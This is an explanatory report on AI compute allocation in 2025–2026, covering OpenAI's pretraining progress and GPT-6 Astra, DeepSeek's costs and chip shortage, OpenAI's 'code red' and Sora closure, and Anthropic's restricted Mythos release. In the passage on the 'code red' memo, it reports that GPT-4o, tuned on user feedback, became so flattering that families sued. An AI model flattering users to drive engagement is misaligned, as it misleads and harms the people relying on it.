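The measure is called log-perplexity, and lower is better. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". A tester gives the model the first three words and notes the probability it assigns to "chocolate". The negative natural logarithm of that probability is 0.69 if the probability is 50%, and 0.51 if it is 60%. The tester repeats this for every token in a text and averages the results.

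OpenAI used text from its own codebase as a test because it knows that this private code is not on the internet. A model can do well on public text because it saw that text during training. OpenAI staff quoted in the notes *GPT 4.5* called the codebase their best test of this kind.

GPT-4.5 predicted the code about as well as GPT-5.5, a model from 2026, while GPT-5.2 was little better than GPT-4, according to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026). The large run had therefore made GPT-4.5 better at predicting text than OpenAI's smaller models, but GPT-5 still beat it at many useful tasks, including coding. Larger pretraining continued to improve OpenAI's models, but the company gained more from post-training in 2025, which fits Epoch AI's explanation well.

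Pretraining then began to improve much faster. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. The typical probability a model gave to the correct token therefore rose by about 2% a year in the first period and about 17% a year in the second.

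These data have several weaknesses:

- The test text is small and consists only of OpenAI's code. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve may be an artifact of the measurement.
- OpenAI changed the way it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the chart may not correct for this. The change could distort comparisons with GPT-4, but it matters less for GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.2, which both came later.
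- The chart shows dates instead of training compute. Raschka would like to see the same results plotted against the number of operations.

The missing compute figures matter most for the argument about scaling, because without them the chart can show that pretraining improved but not how much compute that took. OpenAI may have achieved the recent gains with larger runs, better data or better methods. The results rule out the claim that pretraining had reached a limit by 2025. They don't show whether a larger run would have been worth its price that year, though by Epoch AI's figures it would not have been.

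OpenAI may also have had technical trouble. According to Wallstreetcn, SemiAnalysis told its clients in July 2026 that the company had overcome its pretraining problems. It didn't say what the problems were, and OpenAI has not confirmed them. If they existed, OpenAI made GPT-5 smaller partly because it could not yet train a better large model at a reasonable cost.

### The forecast for GPT-6

In September 2025, Epoch AI predicted that OpenAI would train GPT-6 with far more compute than GPT-5, and probably with more than GPT-4.5. It argued that post-training could not remain cheap for long. By one estimate, developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, a developer spending $2 million on post-training and $200 million on pretraining would be spending $200 million on each after eight months. Tripling post-training would then cost another $400 million,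 as much as tripling pretraining. Developers would again have reason to scale up both, and OpenAI would have many more chips by then.

Epoch AI said it could be wrong if developers run short of good pretraining data or cannot build reinforcement learning tasks quickly enough.

As predicted, GPT-6 almost certainly took more compute to train than GPT-4.5. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, after a delay for safety testing, and said it came from the company's largest training run so far. The run used more than 100,000 GPUs at OpenAI's Stargate site in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The GPUs were Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest*. GPT-4.5 had used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s, which are older and slower. Astra could have needed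 less compute than GPT-4.5 only if its run had been much shorter, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that the run was its largest.

OpenAI has not said how many operations the run took, so it is unclear whether Astra reached the 10^27 that a GPT-5 on the old pattern would have needed. Josh You had not expected any developer to reach that number before 2027.

It is also unclear how much of the increase was in pretraining. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* attributes the model to large investments in pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, but doesn't say how much went to each. In August 2026, an anonymous account that follows OpenAI claimed that the company's largest pretraining run was for a different model, code-named Doug. SemiAnalysis had told its clients that OpenAI was working on a much larger model of that name. Epoch AI's forecast covered the whole final run, so it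 would hold even if most of Astra's extra compute went to reinforcement learning.

In the 13 months between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI released a series of intermediate models, from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.6. Pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3 in February 2026, so customers got some of the benefit before OpenAI finished its largest model.

By the time Astra was ready, OpenAI had enough capacity to sell a model from its largest training run to many customers. It included Astra in its existing paid ChatGPT subscriptions and charged developers $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. According to PC Gamer, Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang said there were already plans to bring 400,000 GPUs online for what comes next.

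## Chinese developers: cheap open models on limited computing capacity

Chinese developers have far fewer chips than OpenAI, partly because the United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China. Even so, several publish open-weight models and charge very little for access to the copies they run themselves. The best known is DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou founded by the hedge fund manager Liang Wenfeng.

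### DeepSeek-R1 and the responses to it

DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 on January 20, 2025. In the company's own tests, R1 beat OpenAI's o1 on several mathematics and reasoning benchmarks, according to UTS's *How Chinese AI Startup DeepSeek Made a Model that Rivals OpenAI*. Anyone could download R1 and use it commercially. DeepSeek also ran it for customers at $2.19 per million output tokens, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1.

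A week later, Sam Altman praised R1 for what it delivered at that price and wrote that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". OpenAI released o3-mini, a cheaper reasoning model, on January 31. R1 doesn't explain that date, because Altman had said on January 17, before R1 came out, that o3-mini was a couple of weeks away. R1 may have influenced the decision to give free users access to o3-mini, which Altman didn't announce until January 23.

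Alibaba released Qwen2.5-Max on January 29, the first day of the Lunar New Year. The holiday launch suggests that Alibaba was in a hurry, but it can't have trained the model in the nine days since DeepSeek released R1. Alibaba also compared the model with DeepSeek's earlier V3 rather than R1.

The evidence is better for Baidu, whose chief executive had openly criticized open-source AI. Baidu made its chatbot free and published its ERNIE 4.5 models, a shift that Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* calls the company's most notable change. According to Epoch AI, Baidu cited DeepSeek as a reason. DeepSeek had also put pressure on Chinese rivals before R1 by cutting its prices sharply in 2024, which started a price war with larger companies, according to Fortune (2025).

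### What R1 and its Chinese rivals cost to develop

Liang said that DeepSeek had built V3, the model underlying R1, in two months for less than $6 million. That figure covered only the final training run, though many people took it as the full cost of matching OpenAI. Filings by two other Chinese developers suggest how much spending such a figure excludes.

MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their spending on research compute when they listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Denain and Wu compared it with the estimated cost of the final runs for models that each company released about a quarter later, since developers pay for research before a release. They converted the operations in each run into dollars:

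cost = operations ÷ (chip's maximum speed × fraction achieved × 3,600) × price per chip-hour.

They assumed that chips run at 15% to 35% of their maximum speed during pretraining, used the same rental prices as Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI, and ran 50,000 simulations that varied the uncertain inputs.

| | OpenAI | MiniMax | Z.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 2024 | October 2024–September 2025 | July 2024–June 2025 |
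| Research compute | $5 billion | $141 million | $216 million |
| Share spent on final runs | 9.6% | 22.6% | 12.3% |
| Implied cost of final runs | about $480 million | about $32 million | about $27 million |

The same formula supports DeepSeek's figure. Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations. Nvidia's H800, a chip made for the Chinese market, can perform about 1.5 × 10^15 8-bit operations a second. At a quarter of that speed, training R1 would have taken 2.9 million chip-hours, or $5.9 million at $2 an hour. If final runs took the same share of research compute at DeepSeek as at MiniMax or Z.ai, the research behind R1 would have cost roughly $26 million to $48 million.

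Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to need fewer experiments. These companies can read published research, hear rumors, study how a rival's model behaves or train on its answers. Simply knowing that a method works saves them from testing many that don't.

MiniMax's higher share fits this idea, but Z.ai's is close to OpenAI's. MiniMax's figure also depends heavily on its Hailuo video models. Without their training runs, its share falls to about 12%, though that is too low because the total still includes Hailuo's research costs. Z.ai's filing leaves out hardware the company owns. The comparison shows that followers still experiment a great deal, but it covers only three developers and the estimates are too uncertain to tell whether followers experiment less than leaders.

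Followers can copy quickly. Epoch AI cites a small academic team that nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. Several developers built reasoning models within months of o1. But even a company that learned a rival's method on release day would need perhaps three months to train its own model, and the rival would keep improving during that time. Leading developers can also copy their followers, especially when the followers publish their models. Epoch AI therefore doubts that copying can make up for a tenfold difference in compute.

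### Customers and research at Alibaba

Justin Lin (Lin Junyang), who led the technical work on Alibaba's Qwen models, said at a conference in Beijing on January 10, 2026 that American companies might have 10 to 100 times as much compute as Chinese ones and put a huge amount of it into next-generation research. At Alibaba, he said, "just fulfilling delivery requirements already consumes the vast majority of our compute" (translated in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*, 2026). He estimated a less than 20% chance that a Chinese company would overtake the American leaders through a fundamental breakthrough within three to five years (Business Today, 2026).

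Lin gave no budget, so his account can't be compared precisely with the known splits at OpenAI and Anthropic. Alibaba also runs a large cloud business, and many of its cloud customers use Qwen. But the difference he described is consistent with having fewer chips. If two developers need the same number of chips to serve their customers, the one with fewer chips in total has a smaller share left for research.

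The shortage influenced what Qwen researchers built. Lin said they experimented on a model with 1.8 billion parameters because they lacked the resources to run every test on one with 7 billion. They later published the small model so that students with little compute could use it. He also thought scarcity encouraged engineers to design algorithms and hardware together, while richer companies wasted chips on models that turned out to be useless. But according to TrendForce, the Qwen team planned to build models with more than 10 trillion parameters, so it evidently did not see efficiency as a substitute for scale.

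Yao Shunyu, a Tencent researcher who had worked at OpenAI, said chip production was a main bottleneck, especially the lithography machines that print circuits. He also said Chinese teams could reproduce a proven method within months but too few people took risks on unproven ones, which he saw as a cultural problem. If he is right, more chips alone would not put Chinese developers ahead.

### Liang's choice to put research first

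Liang described a different response to scarcity at a meeting with investors in May 2026, and a transcript leaked that July. *7300字干货版丨梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？* (李 and 温, 2026) reports that an institutional investor in DeepSeek confirmed the content. However, *来自微信群的“梁文锋谈话实录”（全文）* (Huxiu, 2026) notes that software transcribed the recording and may have gotten names and numbers wrong.

According to the transcript, DeepSeek had computing capacity equivalent to about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips. That is about 1% of Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI five months earlier. Liang chose not to compete hard for consumers and called sales to the public and businesses by-products of research. At one point, DeepSeek did not want to maintain its service for existing chatbot users, but they stayed.

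In The Low Down's translation, he also blames a shortage of high-quality labeled data for holding back post-training, and says that exploring new ideas takes few chips. About half of DeepSeek's core researchers were labeling data. He said more money would not speed this up much because American companies had started earlier and the work took time.

DeepSeek set its prices so that sales would repay the cost of new hardware in ten months, which Liang equated with a roughly sixfold profit. It could therefore charge low prices and still earn high margins. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* recounts that a year earlier, DeepSeek had calculated that its average daily traffic would bring in $562,027 at R1's prices, a profit of 545% over the cost of serving it. That revenue was theoretical because many people used DeepSeek for free, but the calculation implies a serving cost of about $87,000 a day.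 However, DeepSeek could not use its profits to buy advanced chips as easily as an American company could.

### V4 and the shortage of chips in 2026

DeepSeek released its next flagship, V4, on April 24, 2026, 15 months after R1. V4-Pro cost $3.48 per million output tokens and the smaller V4-Flash cost $0.28, according to Gizchina. DeepSeek said V4-Pro's throughput was "currently very limited" because the company lacked high-end computing power. It expected to cut the price substantially after Huawei began shipping Ascend 950 systems in volume in the second half of the year, China AI Dispatch's *The Week the Race Happened* reported.

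DeepSeek cut V4's price sooner. Liang told investors that the company had set the price high because it feared too much demand, then lowered it to a quarter of that level, according to ifeng's *梁文锋四小时投资人会议内容曝光* (2026). The high launch price was a way to ration chips while still releasing the model. DeepSeek made the cut permanent on May 24, according to *The Nvidia Tax is Real*, a post on a Google developer forum.

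Liang also said that demand barely responds to price, so doubling DeepSeek's prices would make little difference to usage. That complicates the explanation, because a high price would then not have limited the load on its chips. The two statements are compatible if he was describing prices after the cut, which almost everyone can afford, and if customers were more sensitive to price when it was four times as high.

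DeepSeek then concentrated on making models cheaper to run. It released V4.1-Flash on September 10 and updated it on October 17. The model has 552 billion parameters but uses only about 8 billion per token when reading and 16 billion when writing, according to Huxiu's *政策、竞争两头夹击，国模未来看昇腾？* (2026). This suits coding agents, which read much more than they write. The October update reduced the cost of a typical agent task from 3.3 yuan to 1.3 yuan (about 45 cents to 18 cents).

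Demand grew anyway. *压力给到梁文锋一边了* (宋, 2026) reports that on November 4, 1.54 million people used DeepSeek's coding tool, Harness, through the company's own service and consumed about 92 trillion tokens. That is nearly four times what OpenRouter handled on an average day in October. Users averaged about 60 million tokens each, largely because agents reread long histories and start other agents. One user reported that three short exchanges had produced 854 requests in about five minutes. Rereading saved text takes much less compute than generating new text, so the token count overstates the load on DeepSeek's chips.

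From November 15, DeepSeek limited free use of its app and website. It blocked long conversations that had been inactive for 72 hours and read only the first 20 pages or 10,000 tokens of a document, attributing both limits to insufficient computing power in app notices, according to Caixin's *分析｜算力掣肘下 国产AI实验室如何保增长* (2026). Some people reached a daily limit in less than two hours, according to Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Sets New Limits for Free Users Due to Insufficient Computing Power* (2026). DeepSeek had already begun charging business customers twice as much at peak times as at quiet ones.

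These limits are good evidence of a real shortage, since they angered users and gave DeepSeek no obvious marketing advantage. Some users offered to pay for a subscription. But DeepSeek did not say whether it used the freed chips for paying customers or for research.

New funding didn't quickly solve DeepSeek's shortage of computing capacity. The company raised 50 billion yuan (about $7 billion) in May, 40% of it from Liang, and completed another funding round in November. Huawei had allotted it 16,000 Ascend 950 chips, fewer than larger internet companies received. By mid-November, nearly seven months after V4, DeepSeek had not released a new Pro model. It planned to start pretraining its next frontier model on Huawei chips no earlier than the end of 2026. Huxiu expects the hard part to be keeping about 10,000 chips communicating and recovering from failures, and it expects no clear result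 before 2027.

There is no evidence that DeepSeek was holding back a finished flagship. Liang said the company would not publish a weaker model while keeping a stronger one for itself. But he wanted the next model to be useful to DeepSeek's own researchers first, so that they could build its successor faster. Safety does not appear to have influenced these plans. ChinaTalk notes that the dangers of highly capable AI never came up in the four-hour meeting.

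### Why a developer short of chips gives a model away

A developer that publishes a model lets other companies compete to run it. The cost of doing so depends on how far they force its price down:

lost profit = requests it can serve × (price if closed − price if open).

Suppose DeepSeek charges six times its cost. A host with more than six times DeepSeek's cost cannot undercut it, so opening the model does not reduce DeepSeek's margin. If a host's cost is only three times DeepSeek's, competition could push the price down by half. DeepSeek's profit per request would then fall by 60%, from five times its cost to twice its cost. Liang said the ten-month rule kept prices low enough to make hosting unprofitable for others. He added that if a company charged 100 times its cost, even a host with 20 times that company's cost could easily undercut it.

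He may be overconfident. Outside teams could run V4-Pro with free, widely used software from the first days after its release, and SemiAnalysis found this software worked very well. DeepSeek's cost advantage over outside hosts shrinks as such software improves.

The formula also implies that a developer with few chips loses less by releasing its model openly. It can serve few requests, so a lower price reduces its revenue only a little. If demand exceeds its capacity, many of the customers who go to other hosts are people it could not have served anyway. OpenAI could lose much more from a lower price because its business is far larger.

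The benefits of openness depend less on how many chips a developer has. When R1 came out, many Chinese companies and government bodies connected DeepSeek's models to their internal systems, often on their own hardware, so DeepSeek gained users without taking up its own chips. It needed no sales staff because customers came by themselves. Liang said that openness also gives employees a sense of achievement and holds the team together, and he called keeping the team stable the one thing he could not compromise on.

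Cheap open models can also reduce what rivals earn. On the day DeepSeek's V4 came out, shares in MiniMax and in Z.ai's parent company fell by more than 9%, according to Fortune (2026). Investors apparently expected the two to lose customers or cut prices. By November, DeepSeek had lost much of its price advantage in China. Z.ai was charging 0.8 yuan per million input tokens and 2.8 yuan per million output tokens, while DeepSeek's off-peak prices for V4.1-Flash were 1 and 4 yuan.

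Openness has other disadvantages. DeepSeek earns nothing when a company runs R1 on its own machines. DeepSeek also cannot withdraw a published model, and richer rivals can study its methods and apply them with far more compute. Liang was not worried about rivals deploying his models. He thought small companies lacked the resources for frontier research and that large ones were too poorly organized for it, so openness suited a company of DeepSeek's size.

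### Developers that keep their best models closed

Other Chinese companies have been less committed to openness. Alibaba had published Qwen models since August 2023, but its January 2026 flagship, Qwen3-Max-Thinking, was proprietary, according to Tech Newsday's *Alibaba unveils new contender in AI language model* (2026). Epoch AI saw signs that Alibaba was moving further toward closed releases. A company with its own cloud has more to gain from closed releases than DeepSeek, because it can serve more of the demand itself. Liang thought Z.ai published its models out of necessity and DeepSeek out of conviction.

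Government policy also affects the choice. Huxiu reports that Chinese export controls on models above 2 trillion parameters now threaten Moonshot AI's plan to sell its 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3 through Amazon's cloud. The controls affect open releases and access that developers sell themselves less directly, so they may discourage licensing deals with foreign cloud companies more than free publication.

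### How far open models trail the frontier

In May 2026, Liang estimated that China was 12 to 18 months behind the United States, according to ifeng's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026). He hoped to shorten the gap to six months, or even three, with a fraction of the compute. His estimate is not a measurement of open-weight models in general, but he was speaking to his own investors and had little reason to exaggerate the gap.

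Epoch AI found in April 2026 that the gap between open models and the best closed ones on its capability index had stayed roughly constant. Tang Jie, Z.ai's founder, had warned in January that the gap might be widening, since American companies keep most of their models closed and open releases can make Chinese progress look better than it is.

DeepSeek has fallen in Artificial Analysis' rankings. In January 2025, R1 ranked second with a score of 89, one point behind o1. In late October 2026, V4.1-Flash ranked 14th with a score of 32. The scores are not comparable because Artificial Analysis changed its index between those dates. The fall in rank also overstates DeepSeek's decline, because V4.1-Flash is a small, cheap model and R1 was a flagship.

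Even a one-year gap is a serious commercial problem, because OpenRouter's customers leave older models quickly. DeepSeek can keep some customers by charging less, but then it needs chips to serve the extra requests. Epoch AI thought the gap was unlikely to narrow much within two to three years because of export controls and slow growth in Chinese chip production.

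## OpenAI moves staff and capacity between products and research

OpenAI has far more chips than DeepSeek, but it also has to drop some projects to free chips for others. In December 2025, it postponed several products to focus on ChatGPT. In March 2026, it announced that it would close its video app, Sora, and concentrate on coding tools and business customers. Both decisions came as rivals were gaining on it.

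### The "code red" of December 2025

Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. The model quickly passed OpenAI's on LM Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and pick the better one. Edwards (2025) reported in *OpenAI CEO declares "code red" as Gemini gains 200 million users* that Google's Gemini app had also added 200 million users in three months. Anthropic had meanwhile edged ahead of OpenAI among corporate clients.

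OpenAI had spent the summer and fall signing contracts for up to $1.4 trillion of data centers and chips. If its slower growth continued, it might be unable to pay for them, according to a Wall Street Journal article that Low (2025) reposted in *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*.

On December 1, Sam Altman sent employees a memo declaring a "code red" and calling for a "surge" to improve ChatGPT, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges 'Code Red' ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025). He postponed work on advertising, AI agents for health and shopping, and a personal assistant called Pulse. MacRumors' *Sam Altman Declares 'Code Red' for ChatGPT, Delays OpenAI Advertising Plans* (2025) reported that he wanted ChatGPT to be faster, more reliable and more personal, and to produce better images. Edwards adds that Altman encouraged staff to transfer temporarily between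 teams. Altman also wanted to pause side projects such as Sora for eight weeks, according to Schechner, Jin and Hagey's *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (2025).

Most of these details come from a leaked memo and from people who spoke to reporters anonymously, but OpenAI executives have confirmed the emergency itself. Fidji Simo, who ran the company's applications business, said the emergency had brought "an increase in resources focused on ChatGPT in general". Mark Chen, the chief research officer, said OpenAI had declared code reds before when it wanted everyone to concentrate on one goal (Bloomberg's *OpenAI Has Declared 'Code Red' Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025)). The number of chips or people OpenAI moved is not public.

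At least one of the delays was short. By January 18, 2026, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, was describing a free, ad-supported version of ChatGPT.

The memo's first priority was to make "better use of user signals", such as which of two answers a ChatGPT user prefers. OpenAI had relied heavily on these signals to train GPT-4o. People who worked on that model told the Journal that the method barely improved its scores on internal tests of science and reasoning, but that users liked the result far more than expected. Some employees had warned that overusing the signals could make a model unsafe. GPT-4o became so flattering that families sued OpenAI, accusing it of putting engagement ahead of safety. OpenAI says it has since limited the influence of user feedback on training.

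### GPT-5.2, ten days later

OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on December 11, less than a month after GPT-5.1. Unnamed sources had told The Verge that the company had moved the release up from later in December to December 9 (TMTPost's *OpenAI Reportedly Accelerates GPT-5.2 Release Following CEO's 'Code Red' Alert*). The Journal's unnamed sources said executives overruled employees who wanted more time to improve the model. The Journal did not report that these employees had safety concerns.

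OpenAI's executives denied that GPT-5.2 was a response to Gemini 3, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates ChatGPT after "Code Red" scramble* (2025). Simo said the code red had helped with the release but was not the reason for its timing, and that the company had worked on the model for many months. Selected customers had already been testing the model for several weeks, so Kahn (2025) inferred in *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind* that OpenAI had finished it before Altman sent his memo.

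The two accounts conflict only about the release date. Even if OpenAI had finished the model in November, it could have moved the launch forward by a week or two. The code red can't have contributed much to GPT-5.2's quality, but it may be why OpenAI didn't spend longer improving the model.

Chen had warned against this kind of hurry in Core Memory's *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025), a podcast interview released on the day of the memo. He said a developer can always ship an incremental update that puts it ahead of a rival for a few weeks or months, but that finding the next big research advance matters much more. He also said OpenAI already had internal models as good as Gemini 3.

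GPT-5.2 put OpenAI ahead on some tests. On OpenAI's own benchmark of professional tasks, it matched or beat human experts 70.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 53.3% for Gemini 3 Pro. But it tied Gemini 3 Pro at 62 points on Artificial Analysis' coding index, where Claude scored 60, according to *OpenAI's Answer to Gemini 3*.

The threat may also have been smaller than Altman first thought. On the day of the release, he said that Gemini 3 had affected OpenAI's metrics "less than feared" (Storyboard18). Altman had an obvious interest in saying so, but consumers tend to switch more slowly than the programmers and companies on OpenRouter. Jenny Xiao, an investor and former OpenAI researcher, argued that the company's real advantage was its users' attachment to ChatGPT, whether or not it had the best model. If she is right, OpenAI would have lost few consumers by waiting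 until later in December, though it might have lost more programmers, many of whom were already choosing Claude.

### How OpenAI divides its research compute

Chen and the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, decide which research projects get chips. Every one to two months, they rank about 300 projects in a spreadsheet. Chen said researchers try to make backroom deals for GPUs, and that the hardest part of the job is telling people OpenAI can't fund their project. He also said exploratory research gets more compute than training the models. That fits Epoch AI's estimate that final training runs took less than a tenth of OpenAI's research compute spending in 2024.

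By June 2026, Chen was giving more direction from the top. In Latent Space's *OpenAI's Research Playbook* (2026), he described choosing three to five big bets for each research group and giving them large blocks of compute. Managers also get a flexible pool to use on ideas they believe in. He said the overall research plan had stayed stable, but the order of the work and the resources for each part could change.

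Ten current and former employees gave a less favorable account to the Financial Times, in an article that The Irish Times ran as *OpenAI's ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026). Researchers had to apply to top executives for computing "credits". According to people close to the company, those who didn't work on language models often got nothing, or too little to test their ideas. The teams behind Sora and the image generator DALL-E felt neglected. Chen rejected this account and said that long-term, foundational research still received "the majority of our compute and investment".

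If Chen meant all of OpenAI's compute, his claim is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's estimate that customers used about half of it in 2025, because nearly all the rest would have had to go to long-term research. His claim is more plausible if he meant only research compute. Both accounts can be true, because experiments for a future GPT model count as long-term research. OpenAI could spend most of its research compute on such experiments and still turn down most ideas that don't involve language models.

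The best-documented refusal involved Jerry Tworek, a vice-president of research who had led work on reasoning models. He wanted to study continual learning, in which a model keeps learning from new data without forgetting what it already knows. People close to him said OpenAI's leaders rejected his requests for more compute and staff. He left in January 2026, saying he wanted to do research that was hard to do at OpenAI. But people familiar with the dispute said Pachocki disagreed with Tworek's scientific approach and considered the company's existing language-model design more promising. Commercial pressure may have made OpenAI less willing to fund both approaches, but the refusal was at least partly a scientific judgment.

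OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in September 2026 that the company had also assigned a quarter of its production engineers to securing its own systems.

### The closure of Sora

OpenAI launched the Sora app in September 2025, and it reached a million downloads faster than ChatGPT had. By January, downloads had fallen 45%, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026). The number of users dropped from about a million to around 500,000 and never recovered, according to The Decoder's summary of a Wall Street Journal investigation. OpenAI announced on March 24, 2026, that it would close the app.

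OpenAI said that a "disciplined focus on where we apply that compute" would help it serve businesses and developers (Gadget Review's *OpenAI's Sora Reportedly Burns $1 Million A Day*). Brockman also gave a technical reason in an interview transcribed by Versolexis, saying that OpenAI builds Sora's models very differently from its GPT reasoning models and that pursuing both was very hard. In September, he said that OpenAI was "so compute bottlenecked" that it had to cut projects, and that it could not prioritize video entertainment (Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*).

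Sora also had problems that more chips would not have solved. It was losing users and had run into copyright disputes, and some employees worried that low-quality videos would damage OpenAI's reputation.

Closing Sora ended a deal with Disney, which had agreed to license more than 200 characters and invest $1 billion in OpenAI. The companies had announced the deal on December 11, during the eight weeks in which Altman wanted Sora paused. Disney had not yet paid anything. The lost investment was small compared with the $122 billion that OpenAI raised in March (The AI Corner's *OpenAI's $122B masterclass*).

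The Journal estimated that Sora cost about $1 million a day, while Forbes estimated $15 million, according to Semafor's *OpenAI shuts down Sora gaming app* (2026). The estimates may refer to different times or count different costs. The higher figure is nearly half of the roughly $34 million a day that Sevilla and colleagues estimate OpenAI spent on computing for all its products in late 2025. It seems unlikely that an app with a million users cost that much for long.

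Even at $1 million a day, Sora was expensive for the number of people using it. With 500,000 users, each cost about $2 a day. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, so each cost at most about 4 cents a day, even if all $34 million a day went to ChatGPT.

At $2 per chip-hour, $1 million a day would rent about 21,000 H100s. That is just over 1% of OpenAI's estimated capacity at the end of 2025, and about half the low end of Epoch AI's estimate of how many chips the company used to train GPT-4.5. Closing Sora could free enough chips for many experiments or coding customers, but not for a flagship training run. OpenAI also canceled training runs for new video models, which may have freed more chips.

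The evidence suggests that most of this capacity went to products. According to The Decoder, OpenAI redirected it toward coding, business software and agents because of competition from Anthropic. The capacity came too late for the early work on Spud, OpenAI's next major family of models. The Information reported on the day of the announcement that OpenAI had already completed Spud's initial development. OpenAI could still have used Sora's chips for later training or to serve the finished models. It did not get them all back at once, because the app was due to close on April 26 and developers' access on September 24, according to *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*. Sora's researchers kept working on simulations of the physical world for robotics, so OpenAI did not give up this line of research entirely.

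The closure was part of a wider change of plan. Earlier in March, Simo had warned employees against "side quests", and OpenAI then announced that it would combine ChatGPT's desktop app, its browser and its coding tool, Codex, into one program (Business Today). In June, Friar said that Codex had just reached 5 million users, up from almost none in January (Podcast Digest, *OpenAI CFO Sarah Friar*). If OpenAI moved Sora's chips to Codex, it moved them from a shrinking product to a fast-growing one.

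### Whether the emergencies held back research

Many of the employees who spoke to the Financial Times thought competition with Google and Anthropic was crowding out original research. OpenAI's later releases only partly support this view. Chen said in December 2025 that the company had spent the previous six months strengthening its pretraining. Kahn reported that Aidan Clark, a vice-president of research, told reporters GPT-5.2 already included pretraining improvements. Progress sped up considerably from February, with GPT-5.3, and in September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra after its largest training run. The code red did not visibly interrupt this work.

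Research outside the main language models suffered more. OpenAI canceled its video training runs, and Tworek left to pursue continual learning elsewhere. We can't tell from OpenAI's releases what such projects would have produced with more compute. Reasoning models were once an unpopular bet too. Chen recalled people at OpenAI asking why the company should work on them when pretraining and post-training were already going well.

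How much a product competes with research also depends on what its customers want. Brockman acknowledged that people who use ChatGPT like a search engine may not benefit directly from a more intelligent model. They may care more about speed and tone, and improving those does little for research into more capable AI. Programmers who give an agent long, difficult tasks benefit from the abilities researchers are trying to develop. The March changes ended more projects than the code red had, but they also brought OpenAI's products closer to its research.

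In December, OpenAI had made the opposite choice, delaying some of its agents to improve ChatGPT. The delayed agents were mainly for shopping and health, so the delay may not have affected Codex. But when Stratechery asked Brockman whether ChatGPT's success had used up GPUs and made OpenAI late to the business market, he conceded there was "some truth" in the idea that the company had been late to agents. ChatGPT may have held back OpenAI's other products as well as its research.

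### Whether revenue pays for the next model

OpenAI's official position is that its products and research support each other. In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (Friar, 2026), its finance chief describes a cycle in which compute produces better models, better models attract customers, and customers' money pays for more compute. She notes that revenue and computing capacity have grown together.

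| Year | Computing power | Annualized revenue | Revenue per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 gigawatts | $2 billion | $10 billion |
| 2024 | 0.6 gigawatts | $6 billion | $10 billion |
| 2025 | about 1.9 gigawatts | more than $20 billion | about $10.5 billion or more |

The steady ratio does not show which caused which. More chips may have let OpenAI serve more customers, or growing demand may have persuaded suppliers and investors to provide more chips. Friar believes extra compute would have brought in customers faster. If so, using more chips to serve customers could pay for a larger training run later, but would leave fewer for research in the meantime.

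OpenAI's customers also don't yet pay for all of its research. Sevilla and colleagues estimate that GPT-5's gross profit had covered only about a third of its development cost when GPT-5.2 replaced it, so investors had to pay for much of the work. In March, OpenAI raised $122 billion, about six times its annualized revenue at the end of 2025. Product sales may help training most by persuading investors that later models will make money.

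Sevilla and colleagues' estimate of $4 billion in gross profit for the two models together by early March 2026 implies that gross profit rose from about $100 million a week before GPT-5.2 to about $180 million afterwards. If revenue had kept tripling every year and margins had stayed the same, it would have risen only to about $140 million. These estimates are too rough to show how much GPT-5.2 or the code red contributed. At $180 million a week, gross profit would total $9.4 billion a year, well below the roughly $15 billion that OpenAI spent on research and development in 2025.

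Users also give OpenAI information it can use in research. Chen said that wide use of its models in mathematics and coding shows where they fail and how long a task they can complete. This information is more useful for building capable models than the votes that made GPT-4o popular. The benefit to research, like revenue, depends on the product, and coding seems to offer more than everyday chat.

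OpenAI has remained short of compute despite more revenue and investment. In June 2026, after OpenAI closed the Sora app and completed its record fundraising, Friar said the company still would not have enough compute that year.

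## Anthropic in 2026: a strong model held back and too little capacity

Anthropic was also short of compute in 2026, and its newest model, Claude Mythos Preview, cost more to run than any model it was selling. In April, Anthropic offered it to only about 50 organizations. Anthropic said it limited access because the model could help criminals attack computer systems. OpenAI told its investors that the reason was a lack of computing capacity, according to Adepu, in *Claude Mythos Delay Sparks Debate on Compute Limits and AI Safety Concerns*.

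### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's staff began using an early version of the model on February 24, 2026. The company had first spent 24 hours checking whether the model might damage its internal systems, a precaution it had never taken before, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026).

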